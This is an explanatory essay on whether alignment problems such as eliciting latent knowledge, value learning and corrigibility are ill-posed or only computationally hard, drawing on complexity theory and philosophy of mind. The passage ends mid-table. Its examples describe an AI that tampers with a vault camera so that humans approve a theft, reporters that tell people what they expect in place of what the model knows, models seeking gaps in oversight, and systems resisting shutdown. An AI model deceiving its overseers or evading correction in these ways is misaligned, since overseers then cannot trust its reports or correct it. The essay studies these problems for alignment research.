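# Ill-posed or computationally hard: diagnosing worst-case alignment problems

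## What is the difference between an ill-posed problem and a computationally hard one?

AI alignment is the study of how to make artificial intelligence systems act as the people who build and use them intend. This is difficult because developers do not write the rules that a modern model follows. They choose a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, and a training procedure changes those numbers until the function's outputs score well on many examples. Two models can score equally well in training but work differently inside, so they may behave differently in situations the examples did not cover.

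Worst-case alignment is the search for training methods that avoid serious misalignment however training shapes the model. A method does not meet this standard if it works on the models people expect to get but would fail on another that training could plausibly produce. Several central problems remain open under this standard. This may be because they are well defined but very hard, or partly because they use words such as "believes", "values" and "manipulates" without settling what would count as a correct answer. A problem is ill-posed when its statement does not determine which answers are correct, and more computing power cannot fix that.

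### The problems at issue

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training a model to report what it knows, including facts that its human evaluators cannot check. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) posed the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, using the example of an AI system that guards a diamond and might tamper with the camera monitoring the diamond. In their terms, the predictor is the part of the system that forecasts observations, and the reporter is an added part that answers questions about what the predictor knows.

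Value learning means trying to get an AI system to infer what people value and act on it. The evidence is what people choose and say, but people choose inconsistently, make mistakes and change their minds.

Corrigibility is an AI system's disposition to accept correction, modification and shutdown by its overseers without resisting or manipulating them. Systems are not corrigible by default, because a system pursuing almost any goal will usually achieve less of that goal if someone switches it off.

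### Builder and breaker

Christiano and colleagues study ELK through a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a training method, and the breaker describes a test case, a possible situation in which the method might fail. The builder then says what reporter the method should produce there, and the breaker answers with a bad reporter that the same training could produce instead. The builder may object that the test case is implausible and press for details. If it does prove implausible, the breaker has to find another one. Otherwise, the builder needs a new method.

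In the opening round, the builder suggests training the reporter only on easy questions, where humans are confident of the answer, hoping it will then answer hard questions honestly. The breaker supposes that the predictor and humans represent the world with different variables. The builder wants a direct translator, a reporter that converts the predictor's representation of the world into human terms. Training could instead produce a human simulator, a reporter that gives the answers a human would reach from the same observations. Both give identical answers to the easy questions, so they earn identical scores. The breaker wins the round because nothing in the method guarantees that training will produce the direct translator.

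The breaker only has to show that the test case is logically consistent and physically possible, not that it is likely. But Christiano and colleagues count a failure only if the model understands the question, gives an unambiguously wrong answer and knows that the answer is wrong, which rules out borderline cases. They also want a method that needs only slightly more computation than training the same model without safeguards, so a breaker can win by showing that a method needs too much computation.

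They hope that the game will end with either a method that looks sound in theory or a test case that defeats every method anyone can think of and undermines the intuition that ELK ought to be possible. Such a test case might mean that no method can meet the demands, that every method needs too much computation, or that builder and breaker never shared a standard for a good answer.

### Five ways in which a problem can resist solution

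Suppose somebody asks which city is the best in the world. A complete database of rents, wages, temperatures and train timetables would not answer the question, because the person has not specified what makes one city better than another. Two people could agree on all the facts and still give different answers.

The request to find x and y, given that x + y = 10, uses only terms with exact meanings, but infinitely many pairs satisfy it, such as 3 and 7 or 5 and 5. A target is underdetermined when several incompatible answers satisfy everything the problem states. The best city can also be underdetermined. If the questioner names rent and climate as the criteria but gives no weights, a cheap cold city and an expensive warm one are both possible answers.

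An underdetermined target is easy to confuse with a shortage of training data. In the opening round of the ELK game, training on the easy questions could produce either of two reporters, but the builder can say which one is wanted. The target would be underdetermined only if the full statement of the problem didn't specify which reporter is wanted.

A problem can be well defined and still have no solution. For example, no x and y satisfy both x + y = 10 and x + y = 11. Both conditions are exact, so anyone can prove that they are inconsistent.

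The halting problem asks whether a given program, run on a given input, will eventually stop or run forever. Each case has a definite answer, but no program can give the right answer in every case. To see why, suppose that such a program, H, existed. A programmer could then use H to write another program, D. Given the text of any program, D uses H to find out whether that program stops when it receives its own text as input. D then does the opposite, running forever if H answers "stops" and stopping if H answers "runs forever". When D is given its own text, it therefore does the opposite of whatever H answers about it. H is wrong about this case, so it cannot exist.

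Waiting does not help either, because a program that has not stopped after a billion years may stop the next day. Mole (2025), in *Computational Complexity*, explains that Alan Turing, who founded the theory of what machines can compute, showed that better hardware does not help for machines in general. More memory or more sophisticated steps may let a machine operate more smoothly, but they do not expand the set of functions it can in principle compute. Problems of this kind are called uncomputable.

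Factoring a large number is different again. The task is to split a number of 2,048 binary digits (about 617 decimal digits) into primes. A solution exists, it is unique, and a program that tries one candidate divisor after another will find it. The trouble is how long that takes. According to Demaine, Gasarch and Hajiaghayi (2025), in *Computational Intractability*, the naive method needs about 2^(L/2) steps for a number of L binary digits, which here means 2^1024. For the fastest known method on ordinary computers, the general number field sieve, they give a believed running time of roughly

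2^(1.93 · L^(1/3) · (lg L)^(2/3)),

where lg is the logarithm to base 2. With L = 2,048 this comes to about 2^121 steps, or more than 10^36. A machine that performed a billion billion steps per second would need billions of years. A problem is intractable when a program could solve it in principle, but only with resources that grow too fast to be available.

Factoring counts as computationally hard only relative to known methods. Demaine and colleagues report no clear consensus on whether a fast classical algorithm exists, and Peter Shor has shown that a quantum computer could factor in a number of steps that grows only moderately with L.

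### Hadamard's conditions

Mathematicians use "ill-posed" in an older, technical sense that overlaps only partly with the one above. It comes up most often in work on inverse problems, which involve recovering a cause from its measured effects, such as an image of the inside of a body from the X-rays that pass through it. *Introduction to Regularization and Learning Methods for Inverse Problems* (Bednarski and Roith, 2025) gives three conditions for a well-posed problem, which go back to the mathematician Jacques Hadamard in 1902: a solution exists for every set of data, the solution is unique, and it changes continuously with the data. A problem that fails any of these conditions is ill-posed.

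Each of these conditions can fail on its own. Noise can turn a measurement into one that no real object could have produced, and then no exact solution exists. Uniqueness fails in a technique for imaging very small objects from the pattern of light they scatter. Moving the object sideways doesn't change the recorded pattern, so the object's position can't be determined from it.

Bednarski and Roith illustrate continuity, the subtle condition, with differentiation, which calculates how steeply a measured curve rises or falls. If the measurement contains a small error δ sin(2πkx), a ripple of height δ that repeats k times over the measured interval, the calculated slope contains an error of 2πkδ cos(2πkx). With δ = 0.001 and k = 1,000, the measurement is off by at most 0.001, but the slope can be off by more than 6. Increasing k while keeping δ fixed makes the slope error grow without limit.

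Two of Hadamard's conditions have counterparts among the five difficulties. The University of California San Diego's lecture notes *Well-posed problems* call a problem overdetermined if it has too many conditions and sometimes no solution, and underdetermined if it has too few and sometimes several. These cases match the pair of clashing equations and the single equation x + y = 10. Hadamard's usage otherwise differs from the one here. He counts a problem with no solution as ill-posed, but here it is well defined, because a proof that no solution exists answers the question. He also counts an unstable problem as ill-posed, although its correct answer may be definite and merely hard to recover from imperfect data.

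The larger difference is that Hadamard's conditions apply to a problem already stated mathematically, with a known set of candidate solutions and a known rule linking solutions to data. "The best city" has not been defined in that way. When alignment researchers worry that "what the model really believes" is ill-posed, they often mean that nobody has written down the equation, which is a more basic problem than an equation having two solutions.

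Mathematicians have ways to repair problems that are ill-posed in the mathematical sense. Almasy (2009), in *Inverse Problems in Classical and Quantum Physics*, notes that one can often ensure a solution exists by enlarging the set of permitted solutions, and make it unique by reducing that set. Prior information about the solution, such as that it is smooth, can restore stability. These repairs work, but they add content to the problem. If we add the rule x = y to x + y = 10, the answer is 5 and 5; if we add x − y = 2, it is 6 and 4. Either rule makes the problem well-posed, but the original problem gives no reason to prefer one. A physicist who assumes a smooth signal can usually defend that assumption from what is known about the apparatus. Someone who adds a rule to pin down human values must also defend it, but it is much less obvious what could justify the choice.

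### What makes a problem computationally hard

Computer scientists measure difficulty by how the number of steps grows with the length of the input, n. Growth is polynomial if some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³, bounds the number of steps, and exponential if n is in the exponent, as in 2ⁿ. The table assumes a machine that performs a billion steps per second.

| n | n³ steps | Time | 2ⁿ steps | Time |
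|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 1 microsecond | 1,024 | 1 microsecond |
| 30 | 27,000 | 27 microseconds | about 1 billion | 1 second |
| 50 | 125,000 | 125 microseconds | about 10^15 | 13 days |
| 100 | 1 million | 1 millisecond | about 10^30 | 40 trillion years |

On a machine a thousand times as fast, the n³ method can handle inputs ten times as long in the same time, but the 2ⁿ method can handle inputs just ten or so units longer. Polynomial time is only a rough stand-in for "practical". Demaine and colleagues point out that an algorithm with a running time of n^100 would be useless, though it would at least use a cleverer method than trying every possibility.

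It is usually very hard to prove that no fast algorithm exists for a problem, so computer scientists compare problems using reductions. A reduction is a quick procedure that converts every instance of problem A into an instance of problem B with the same yes-or-no answer. For example, let A be the problem of deciding whether a party includes 20 guests who all know each other, and B the problem of deciding whether it includes 20 guests who are all strangers to each other. Swapping "knows" and "does not know" for every pair of guests converts A into B. A fast method for B therefore gives a fast method for A, so if A has no fast method, neither does B. This is why computer scientists show that a new problem is hard by converting a known hard problem into it. Converting the new problem into the hard one would show only that the new problem is no harder.

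The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a short piece of evidence lets anyone check a "yes" quickly. Mole's example is a jigsaw puzzle, which may take a long time to put together but only a glance to check. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it. NP contains infinitely many problems, but in the early 1970s Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin independently proved that all of them reduce to one: deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a logical formula's variables makes the formula true. After that, researchers could show that another problem is NP-hard with a single reduction from the formula problem, and they have since found thousands of NP-hard problems.

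An NP-hardness proof shows that a polynomial-time method for the problem would yield one for every problem in NP. Most specialists think no such method exists (88% of the theorists in a 2019 poll that Demaine and colleagues cite), but nobody has proved it. Factoring is in NP but is not known to be NP-hard.

Every step of an NP-hardness proof needs an exact statement of the problem, because a reduction has to preserve the right answer, so one must exist. Nobody can prove that finding the best city is NP-hard, because "best" is undefined. Nor can anyone prove it of "find out what the model believes" until somebody specifies what would count as a correct finding.

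### Two meanings of "worst case"

In complexity theory, the worst case is the hardest input of a given length. Mole explains that theorists use this convention because a programmer can make any problem look easy on chosen inputs by storing the answers in a table, so we learn little about the problem from success on those inputs. The drawback is that worst-case results can depend on contrived inputs. For example, certain questions about the video game Tetris are NP-hard, even when the player knows all the coming pieces, because one can translate hard logic problems into sequences of pieces. Those sequences are designed to be difficult, so the proof doesn't show how hard it is to play well on the random sequences that players meet.

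In worst-case alignment, "worst case" means the worst of the different models that training might produce. The training method stays fixed, and the breaker looks for a possible outcome of training in which the method fails.

Shlegeris (2021), in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, argues that people often conflate several different reasons for making worst-case assumptions. One is that a misaligned model that is already running may search for gaps in its overseers' checks, so they can't rely on dangerous actions being rare. The training procedure, by contrast, does not look for misaligned models. If half of the models it might find were aligned, there would be an even chance of getting an aligned one. The wish for a general solution can still justify worst-case assumptions about training. Cryptographers assume that somebody reads every message, though they know this is seldom true, because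 a method that works under that assumption also works in every easier situation.

Christiano and colleagues add two reasons to study the worst case. A method that relies on AI systems being unable to outsmart people could fail soon after the systems gain that ability, perhaps with little warning. Testing ideas against simple invented cases is also faster than waiting for experiments. Neither these reasons nor a breaker's victory shows that the worst case will occur.

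Failure under one meaning does not imply failure under the other. An NP-hardness proof is not automatically a counterexample for the breaker, because the hard inputs might never arise inside any model that training could produce. The breaker has to describe a plausible model in which they do. A method can also run quickly on every input and still fail the alignment standard. Training on easy questions fails it because the method may produce the wrong reporter, however fast it runs.

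### Why the diagnosis matters

When a problem's target is undefined, someone has to define it, and finding a definition can be a large part of the work. Demaine and colleagues give an example involving routes through networks. In 1736 Leonhard Euler found a simple criterion for whether a network has a round trip that uses every link exactly once. In modern terms, every junction must have an even number of links. Mathematicians later looked for a similar characterization of the networks with a round trip that visits every junction exactly once. They did not find one, and the search was not well defined, because nobody had said what would count as a characterization. The theory of NP-hardness replaced this search with a precise question, whether a polynomial-time test exists, and gave good reason to expect that none does. Anyone who had called the original problem computationally hard would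 have been roughly right, but could not have shown it until somebody made the question precise.

If the target is underdetermined, we have to add a condition or show that any of the remaining answers will do. If the requirements are inconsistent, we have to drop or weaken one of them, and searching for a method that satisfies them all is wasted effort. If the problem is uncomputable, no program can handle every case, so we have to settle for one that handles a restricted class of cases or sometimes answers "don't know".

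Intractability leaves the most room for workarounds. One is to accept an approximate answer. In the set cover problem, the task is to cover every item using as few of the given collections as possible. Finding the smallest number is NP-hard, but a simple greedy algorithm always comes within a factor of about ln n, where n is the number of items. No polynomial-time algorithm can improve that factor by any fixed percentage unless P = NP. Extra information can help even more. Someone who knows one of the two prime factors of a 2,048-bit number can find the other with a single division. Special structure can also make a problem easier. A problem can be hard for networks in general but easy for the networks that occur in practice, and whoever trains a model has some influence over its structure.

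## How can one tell which kind of difficulty a problem has?

A problem can stay unsolved for years because people lack a definition or because they lack a fast enough algorithm, and the failed attempts alone don't show which. Four tests help to tell these situations apart, but each can mislead, usually because people mistake a result about a simplified version of the problem for a result about the original.

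### The unlimited-computation test

One test is to ask whether anyone could write a program that solves the problem if computing power were unlimited. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies alignment theory, used this test to choose its research topics. *MIRI's Approach* (2015), a post by Nate Soares, divides open problems in AI into those that researchers can already solve in principle but not in practice, and those that nobody could solve even by brute force. MIRI works on the second kind.

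Chess is the standard example. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe wrote an essay about the Mechanical Turk, an exhibition machine that appeared to play chess. He correctly concluded that a person was hiding inside, but he also argued that no machine could play chess at all. He reasoned that wheels and gears can do arithmetic because each step follows necessarily from the one before, whereas in chess no move follows necessarily from the last and the opponent may do anything.

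*Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) explained how a machine could choose its moves. The program lists every legal move, every legal reply to each, and so on until every line of play has ended. It marks the final positions as wins, draws or losses and works backwards. Each earlier position takes the value of the best next position for the machine if the machine is to move, or the worst if the opponent is. The opponent's freedom to choose, which Poe thought made machine chess impossible, only adds branches to the tree of possible games. The tree is finite because the rules limit how long a game can go on without a capture or a pawn move.

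It is also enormous. *Shannon's 1950 chess paper* (Hsu, 2013) gives about 30 legal moves in a typical position, so there are about 1,000 possibilities for one move by each side and 1,000^40 = 10^120 lines of play in a 40-move game. A machine that examined a billion billion lines per second would need 10^102 seconds. In the same paper, Shannon therefore described a practical program that would search a smaller tree and estimate the value of the unfinished positions where the search stopped, for instance by counting pieces. Later programmers found ways to skip branches that cannot affect the choice, and Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997.

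The test is useful because a program has to contain every rule it relies on. *Unbounded analysis*, an article from the alignment reference site Arbital, describes an imaginary philosopher whose theory is that a chess program should pick the move with the most "ideal goodness". A programmer could write the code that displays the board and reads the moves, using random numbers as placeholders for goodness, but would then get stuck on computing goodness because the theory never specified how. Trying to write the program on a whiteboard would expose the same gap sooner.

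But chess was as well defined in 1836 as in 1950. Its rules already settled who had won any finished game, and Poe lacked only the idea of searching a tree. So a pass is more informative than a failure, because it shows that the problem, as the program states it, is well defined and computable. A failure may mean that the target is undefined, the requirements are inconsistent, the problem is uncomputable, or nobody has had the right idea yet.

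MIRI's own example is hard to place among these. In it, a computer the size of Jupiter has the goal of making as much diamond as possible, where "diamond" means carbon atoms bound to four other carbon atoms. Nobody knows how to write that program. An easier goal would be to score well on a box that displays pictures, asks questions about them and scores the answers. A brute-force program could try every hypothesis about the box up to some length, discard those that conflict with its observations, and give the answers that the remaining hypotheses predict will score best. It would not need to know what any hypothesis is about. (The box has to be indestructible, or the best-scoring plan will probably be to break it open and change the score.) The diamond problem has no such score, so the program would have to find the carbon atoms in its own model of the world, and find them again after it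 learned that atoms consist of smaller particles. The test shows that the gap is between the definition of diamond and the program's model, but not whether a definition or an algorithm is missing.

Assuming unlimited computation can also remove the part of the problem that mattered. Suppose an AI system is designing a successor that should keep its goals. With unlimited computation, it could check this by simulating the successor exactly. But the designer would then have to be larger than the successor, so each generation would be weaker than the last. The simulation also wouldn't show how to trust a system whose exact actions can't be predicted. *Unbounded analysis* recommends making whatever the assumption removed a new requirement and trying again.

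One reader of MIRI's post raised a different worry, that more computing power might make a problem harder. Soares replied that a program can always leave the extra power unused. That reply does not answer another reader's objection, that assuming unlimited computing power could still direct attention to the wrong questions. An agent with unlimited resources might keep one true model of the world, and we could ask what happens when that model turns out to contain no carbon atoms. A limited agent would switch between several models, so we would need to ask how to keep them linked.

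### AIXI: defined but uncomputable

AIXI is a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. At each step it takes an action and receives an observation and a reward, and it tries to collect as much reward as possible in an environment it does not know. According to *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020), it is optimal in the sense that no other agent does better in all possible environments. At step k it chooses

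a_k = argmax over a_k of Σ_{o_k r_k} … max_{a_m} Σ_{o_m r_m} (r_k + … + r_m) · Σ_{q : U(q, a_1…a_m) = o_1r_1…o_mr_m} 2^(−ℓ(q)).

The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each q is a program that might describe the environment, and U is a universal computer that runs it. The last sum keeps only the programs that, given the agent's actions, produce exactly the observations o and rewards r. Each has weight 2^(−ℓ(q)), where ℓ(q) is its length in bits, so a 10-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as a 20-bit one. The bracket adds up the rewards from now until the final step, m. The alternating sums and maxima look ahead as Shannon's method does, but use a weighted average over what the environment may do instead of the opponent's best reply.

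Every symbol here has an exact meaning, so AIXI is fully defined. But no program can compute the result, because no general method can determine which of the programs q halt. AIXI therefore fails the unlimited-computation test if the test is read literally.

How far AIXI is from being computable depends on exactly how the problem is stated. Some uncomputable functions still have an anytime algorithm, which keeps revising its answer and eventually settles on the right one, though we can't tell from its output when it has settled. *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009) describes AIXI as "only asymptotically computable", but Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *On the Computability of AIXI* that AIXI in its standard form has no anytime algorithm. One does exist if we accept an agent whose expected reward is within some small ε of the best possible. Even so, the 2009 paper builds a working agent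 by replacing the sum over all programs with a manageable class of predictors, and the full look-ahead with random sampling.

The definition also assumes that AIXI stands outside its environment and exchanges only signals with it. *Unbounded analysis* notes that nobody has a comparable specification for an agent that could take drugs or drop an anvil on its own head. Adding a term to AIXI's formula for "the value of all effects on the agent's own hardware" would only name the unsolved part, even though the result would look like a definition.

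### The type test

*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) is Michael Winer's personal account of the work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which also published the ELK report. One ingredient on his list is "something to align to". He asks for a mathematically well-defined function, "even a slow and impractical one", that assigns goodness scores to a model's outputs, or perhaps to states of the world.

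The type test requires a function that judges outcomes, while the unlimited-computation test requires a program that achieves good ones. Poe could have written down the function for chess, since the rules assign a result to every finished game. Nobody can write one for "the best city" until somebody picks and weights the criteria. The type test therefore distinguishes a missing target from a missing method, whereas a failure like Poe's could come from either.

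This test is too easy to pass. A function that counts how often users press an approval button is well defined, but an AI system could raise the count by misleading the users. Winer treats the difference between making the world good and making the user think it is good as a real technical problem, and he concedes that ARC has spent very little time lately on what to align to. Passing the test also doesn't show that the function is the only candidate. Two people who weight rent and climate differently can each write a well-defined function for "the best city" without showing that theirs is what the phrase meant.

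Research can sometimes progress even when a problem fails the test. ARC's researchers call their methods "mechanistic", which roughly means that they refuse to assume that behavior they have not seen resembles behavior they have, but Winer says they have no clear definition of the word. They have still found an algorithm, with a precisely stated advantage, that estimates the average output of a simple kind of neural network from its weights more efficiently than running the network on random inputs. The lack of a precise definition is a bigger obstacle for mechanistic anomaly detection, the hope of noticing when a model's output looks good for the wrong reasons. Winer reports that nobody has turned this hope into a well-defined conjecture, and that he cannot begin to say how it would work.

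### The clear-case test

The clear-case test checks whether a single counterexample from the breaker is a failure under every reasonable reading of the disputed word. If a thief replaces the diamond with a fake and the reporter answers that the diamond is in the room, the answer is wrong on any reading. If the thief instead chips off a third of the stone and leaves the rest, whether "the diamond" is still there depends on what counts as the same diamond, so the breaker cannot win with this case.

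*How to do theoretical research, a personal perspective*, a guide to the style of work behind the ELK report, recommends reaching exact verdicts on a few cases and accepting uncertainty about many others. In one of its examples, each of two cameras shows a diamond if the diamond is there or if someone has hacked that camera. The table compares three rules a reporter might use to answer "is the diamond there?"

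| Diamond there? | Cameras hacked | Rule 1: the diamond is there | Rule 2: both cameras show it | Rule 3: it is there and neither camera is hacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | None | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | One | Yes | Yes | No |
| No | One | No | No | No |
| No | Both | No | Yes | No |

The last row is enough to rule out relying on the cameras. The guide leaves open whether the rule in the final column is acceptable. In the second row, that rule gives a false answer if the question is literally about the diamond, but a sensible one if the question is whether everything is as it should be.

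A training method can build in the same tolerance. Christiano and colleagues suggest comparing each answer with an alternative and penalizing it only if it is unambiguously worse. One limitation they see is that, if the diamond did stay in the room, a reporter that gave it a 10% chance of staying was not unambiguously worse than one that gave it 90%.

The test can show that part of a target is definite, but not how large that part is or whether the harm lies within it. Christiano and colleagues describe a ten-second advertisement, designed by a brilliant marketer, that leads a viewer to decide five years later to devote his life to making paperclips. He can look back over how he reached that decision and find nothing wrong. They exclude manipulation this subtle from the version of ELK they study and hope to handle it another way. A method could pass every clear case without addressing this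 one. Agreement among judges is also weaker evidence when they share a background, since they may all overlook the same reading.

### The reduction test

One way to show that a problem is hard is to encode a known hard problem in it. Suppose a developer wants a checker that takes any AI program and decides whether it will ever send a certain command. For any program P, the developer can write an AI program that runs P in a sealed simulation and sends the command if and only if P halts. A checker that was right about every AI program would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such checker exists.

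The proof is sound, but it covers all possible programs. The developer needs an answer about only one system, and can choose one that is easier to check, such as one that always stops within an hour. NP-hardness proofs, such as the one for Tetris, need the same caution. When people can solve particular instances quickly, *How to do theoretical research, a personal perspective* suggests asking what structure those instances have.

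Winer writes that most cryptographers believe one can scramble any program so thoroughly that no polynomial-time observer learns anything from the finished code beyond its inputs and outputs. If a model's weights could hide its workings in this way, analyzing the finished model would be hopeless in the worst case. ARC plans instead to watch the training process and record each piece of structure as training adds it. This changes the formal problem, because the analyst now receives the history of the weights as well as their final values, so the argument about finished code no longer applies. The new problem may still be infeasible, and Winer admits that ARC does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of this kind.

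Failing to find a reduction from a known hard problem is weak evidence that a problem is ill-posed. Factoring, for example, is well defined, yet it has no known NP-hardness proof and no known fast classical algorithm. Being unable even to state what a reduction would be, as with the problem of finding the best city, suggests that the problem is missing a definition.

### Must the definition come first?

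The history of probability theory supports both defining a problem formally before trying to solve it and starting work without a formal definition. MIRI comes close to recommending the first, writing that until we have a formal understanding of a problem, we cannot be quite sure what the problem is. It points out that mathematicians and philosophers argued themselves into paradoxes about probability for centuries, until Andrey Kolmogorov and others gave the theory firm foundations. But Blaise Pascal and Pierre de Fermat worked out how to divide the stakes of an unfinished game in 1654, nearly three hundred years before Kolmogorov's axioms.

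Turing's work on computability is a better guide to when a definition is needed. In 1928 David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann asked for a mechanical method that would decide whether any given statement of logic is valid. Nobody had defined "mechanical method". If someone had found one, mathematicians could have seen that it was mechanical by following its steps, without a definition. But Turing needed a definition to prove that no such method exists, because the proof had to cover all possible methods. He gave the definition in 1936, in the same paper as the proof. A rule that definitions must come before any attempt at a result would have required him to separate the two, even though he learned what the definition had to do by attempting the proof.

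Christiano and colleagues leave most details of a proposal vague and fill them in only when the builder and breaker cannot tell who is winning. They compare this to a mathematician who leaves a proof informal but expects that someone could formalize it. If a vague counterexample proves hard to make precise, they take that as a sign that they relied too much on their intuitions.

Christiano has acknowledged elsewhere that the imprecise problem statement is a reason to be more skeptical about worst-case alignment than about other theoretical problems. He answers that cryptography began in a similar way, with researchers telling stories about how an eavesdropper might learn something about a secret and then developing exact definitions of security from those stories. He also grants that a story about the world can't be fully specified the way a network can.

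He therefore looks for a method and an impossibility argument at the same time. When every method looks doomed, he tries to combine the failures into an impossibility argument, which he would count as a kind of success. Nancy Lynch, who proved many impossibility results in the theory of distributed computing, says she and her colleagues also pursued both directions, working on one until they got stuck and then switching to the other. She advises against pursuing only the impossibility proof, because the task may turn out to be possible.

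An impossibility argument can also help in writing the definition. In the camera example, suppose that a single hack affects both cameras, so that each shows a diamond if the diamond is there or if the hack has occurred. Swapping "diamond" and "hack" then changes nothing in the model, so no rule based on the model's structure can tell which is which. *How to do theoretical research, a personal perspective* recommends going back to the real case and asking what the model left out. Real diamonds and hacks differ in many ways, such as whether there is any weight on the pedestal. Either the definition has to mention some such difference, or the builder has to explain how a reporter could do without it.

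## Is there a fact about what a model believes?

Eliciting latent knowledge means getting a model to report what it knows. If there is no fact about what a model knows, no report can be right or wrong, and the problem is ill-posed. Philosophers raised the same doubt about people long before language models existed.

### The SmartVault and its two reporters

Christiano and colleagues use the example of the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery for protecting a diamond. The owner can watch the diamond through a camera but cannot operate the machinery well enough to stop a clever thief, so an AI system operates it. The system's predictor forecasts what the camera will show, given the video so far and a proposed sequence of actions. People judge whether the forecasts look good, another model learns to predict their judgments, and the system carries out the actions whose forecast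 looks best.

That search can also find actions that leave the room looking fine after the diamond is gone, such as putting a picture of the diamond in front of the camera. People see a diamond in the forecast and approve. But the predictor could hardly forecast a tampered camera's view unless something inside it reflected the tampering. The reporter is there so that people can ask about the tampering.

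Christiano and colleagues make the two possible reporters precise by supposing that the predictor and the human each reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables with arrows running from each variable to those that depend on it. The predictor's net might have a variable for what is at each point in space, while the human's might have a single variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "in the vault", "in the robber's bag" and "out of the country". The direct translator finds the diamond among the predictor's points and reports which of the human's values matches that location. The human simulator doesn't use the points, and instead infers what a person would conclude from the video and the actions. If the diamond has been stolen but a tampered camera still shows it, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone and the human simulator answers that it is there.

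The two score equally well in training as long as the people who label the data make no mistakes. If a labeler makes a mistake, the human simulator scores better because it copies the mistake.

Christiano and colleagues also give a version of the example with exact rules. The world is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to the state of their neighbors. The predictor reasons about individual cells. People see only the total number of live cells in each 1,000 by 1,000 block, and from these totals they infer objects, such as a five-cell pattern that moves diagonally. When asked how likely this object is to be at a certain place, the direct translator adds up the probability of every history in which the right pattern of cells is there. The human simulator converts each history into block totals and reports what a person would infer from them. The correct answer is clear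 because the example includes a dictionary that gives the cell pattern for each object. It is less clear what should count as "active", which people in this world call anything that grows and shrinks unpredictably.

ARC described the core difficulty of ELK as learning to map between an AI system's model of the world and a human's. A trained network doesn't come with this mapping, and the argument that ELK is ill-posed depends on the possibility that several different mappings would fit the network equally well.

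### Why there may be nothing definite to report

W. V. O. Quine, in *Word and Object* (1960), imagined a linguist who hears speakers of an unknown language say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The word might mean "rabbit", but it might also mean "undetached rabbit part" or "brief stage in the life of a rabbit". Pointing does not help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at its parts and its present stage. The linguist could ask whether this is the same gavagai as before, but must first decide which of the speakers' words means "same", and translating that word differently can make the same answer fit a different meaning of "gavagai". Quine concluded that incompatible translation manuals could each fit everything the speakers are disposed to say, and that no further fact would make one of them correct.

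A researcher who studies a neural network has far more evidence than Quine's linguist, because she can read every number in the network, change some of them and run it again. But she lacks a rule for matching patterns of numbers to statements, and collecting more numbers doesn't give her one. Christiano and colleagues see a similar danger when a familiar concept corresponds to a very complicated function of a model's internals. If the translation is more complicated than the predictor, a reporter can more or less make up the structure that people hope to find there.

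David Lewis took a more hopeful view in "Radical Interpretation" (1974). He supposed that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl and want to work out what Karl believes, wants and means. Lewis proposed constraints that any good interpretation should satisfy. For example, Karl's beliefs and desires should make sense of what he does, and he should mostly believe what is reasonable given his evidence (a principle of charity). If someone showed that two very different interpretations satisfied every known constraint perfectly, Lewis would have taken this as proof that we had not yet found all the constraints.

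Lewis was confident that the constraints exist, but he did not have a proof. Charity is a risky constraint to apply to the SmartVault, because if we assume that the model believes whatever a sensible person would believe after watching the video, we get the human simulator's answers. To avoid this, charity would have to account for everything the predictor learned in training, including things that people never learned, and then we could no longer use ourselves as the standard.

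Daniel Dennett takes a position between these two in "Real Patterns" (1991). He argues that to say a system has a belief is to describe a pattern in its behavior, and that the pattern is real if it lets us predict the behavior with much less computation than we would need if we worked from the physical details. He also uses the Game of Life as an example. An observer who recognizes a five-cell glider can predict where it will be in a hundred steps without computing the state of every cell. But two observers may find different patterns in the same behavior and make different errors in their predictions, and Dennett holds that there may then be no deeper fact about what the system believes. His view allows for cases where every useful description agrees, and the diamond could be one of them.

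### Two definitions and their counterexamples

Defining knowledge as a physical relation between a system and its surroundings might let us avoid interpretation altogether. Mutual information, which measures how much the state of one thing tells us about the state of another, is an obvious candidate, but it can give the wrong result. Flint (2021), in *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action*, describes a go-kart that drives straight until it bumps into a wall, corrects its course and carries on, while recording data from many sensors on a hard drive. This kart has more mutual information with the track than a kart that models each turn and plans for it, so by this definition it knows the track better, even though its recordings never affect how it drives.

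Flint next considers defining knowledge by its effect on action. Suppose we freeze the world as a kart enters a right turn and swap the turn for a left one. The planning kart will do worse than if it had been approaching a left turn all along, because it has already started committing to the right turn. The other kart will do equally well in both cases. The drop in performance could then measure how much a system knows. This measure classifies both karts correctly, including the one with the hard drive.

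Defining knowledge by the actions that depend on it fails in the case of a ship whose crew are mapping a coastline. If the ship sinks before anyone uses the map, the definition implies that nobody aboard gained any knowledge, even though anyone who boarded the ship could have seen an accurate map taking shape.

John Wentworth, replying to Flint, suggested treating information as a limit on which actions are possible. A smith who cannot tell two kinds of iron apart has to treat them alike, but a note identifying the iron lets him treat them differently. By this standard, the map would count as knowledge if a sailor could have steered by it. In another reply, Charlie Steiner said that we call the map knowledge because we expect people to be able to read maps, so we cannot identify it as knowledge from its atoms without also modeling its possible readers. For ELK, the reader would be the reporter,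 and what the model "knows" would depend partly on how much work we allow the reporter to do.

### ARC's criteria for a clear failure

Christiano and colleagues don't expect a formal definition of knowledge until someone has solved ELK, and they rely on human judgment in the meantime. To guide that judgment, they list seven features that together strongly suggest a model knew a better answer than the one it gave.

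To see how the list works, suppose a thief swaps the diamond for a glass copy that glints a little differently. People watching the video do not notice, but the predictor forecasts the glints correctly. When someone asks whether the diamond is still on the pedestal, the reporter outputs "yes".

| What the case should show | The glass copy |
|---|---|
| The question is unambiguously about something in the world | It is about where a stone is, and has nothing to do with the model's intentions |
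| The two answers are very different | The whole diamond is either on the pedestal or gone |
| The thing has observable effects that people roughly understand | Diamonds sparkle, and they stay put unless something moves them |
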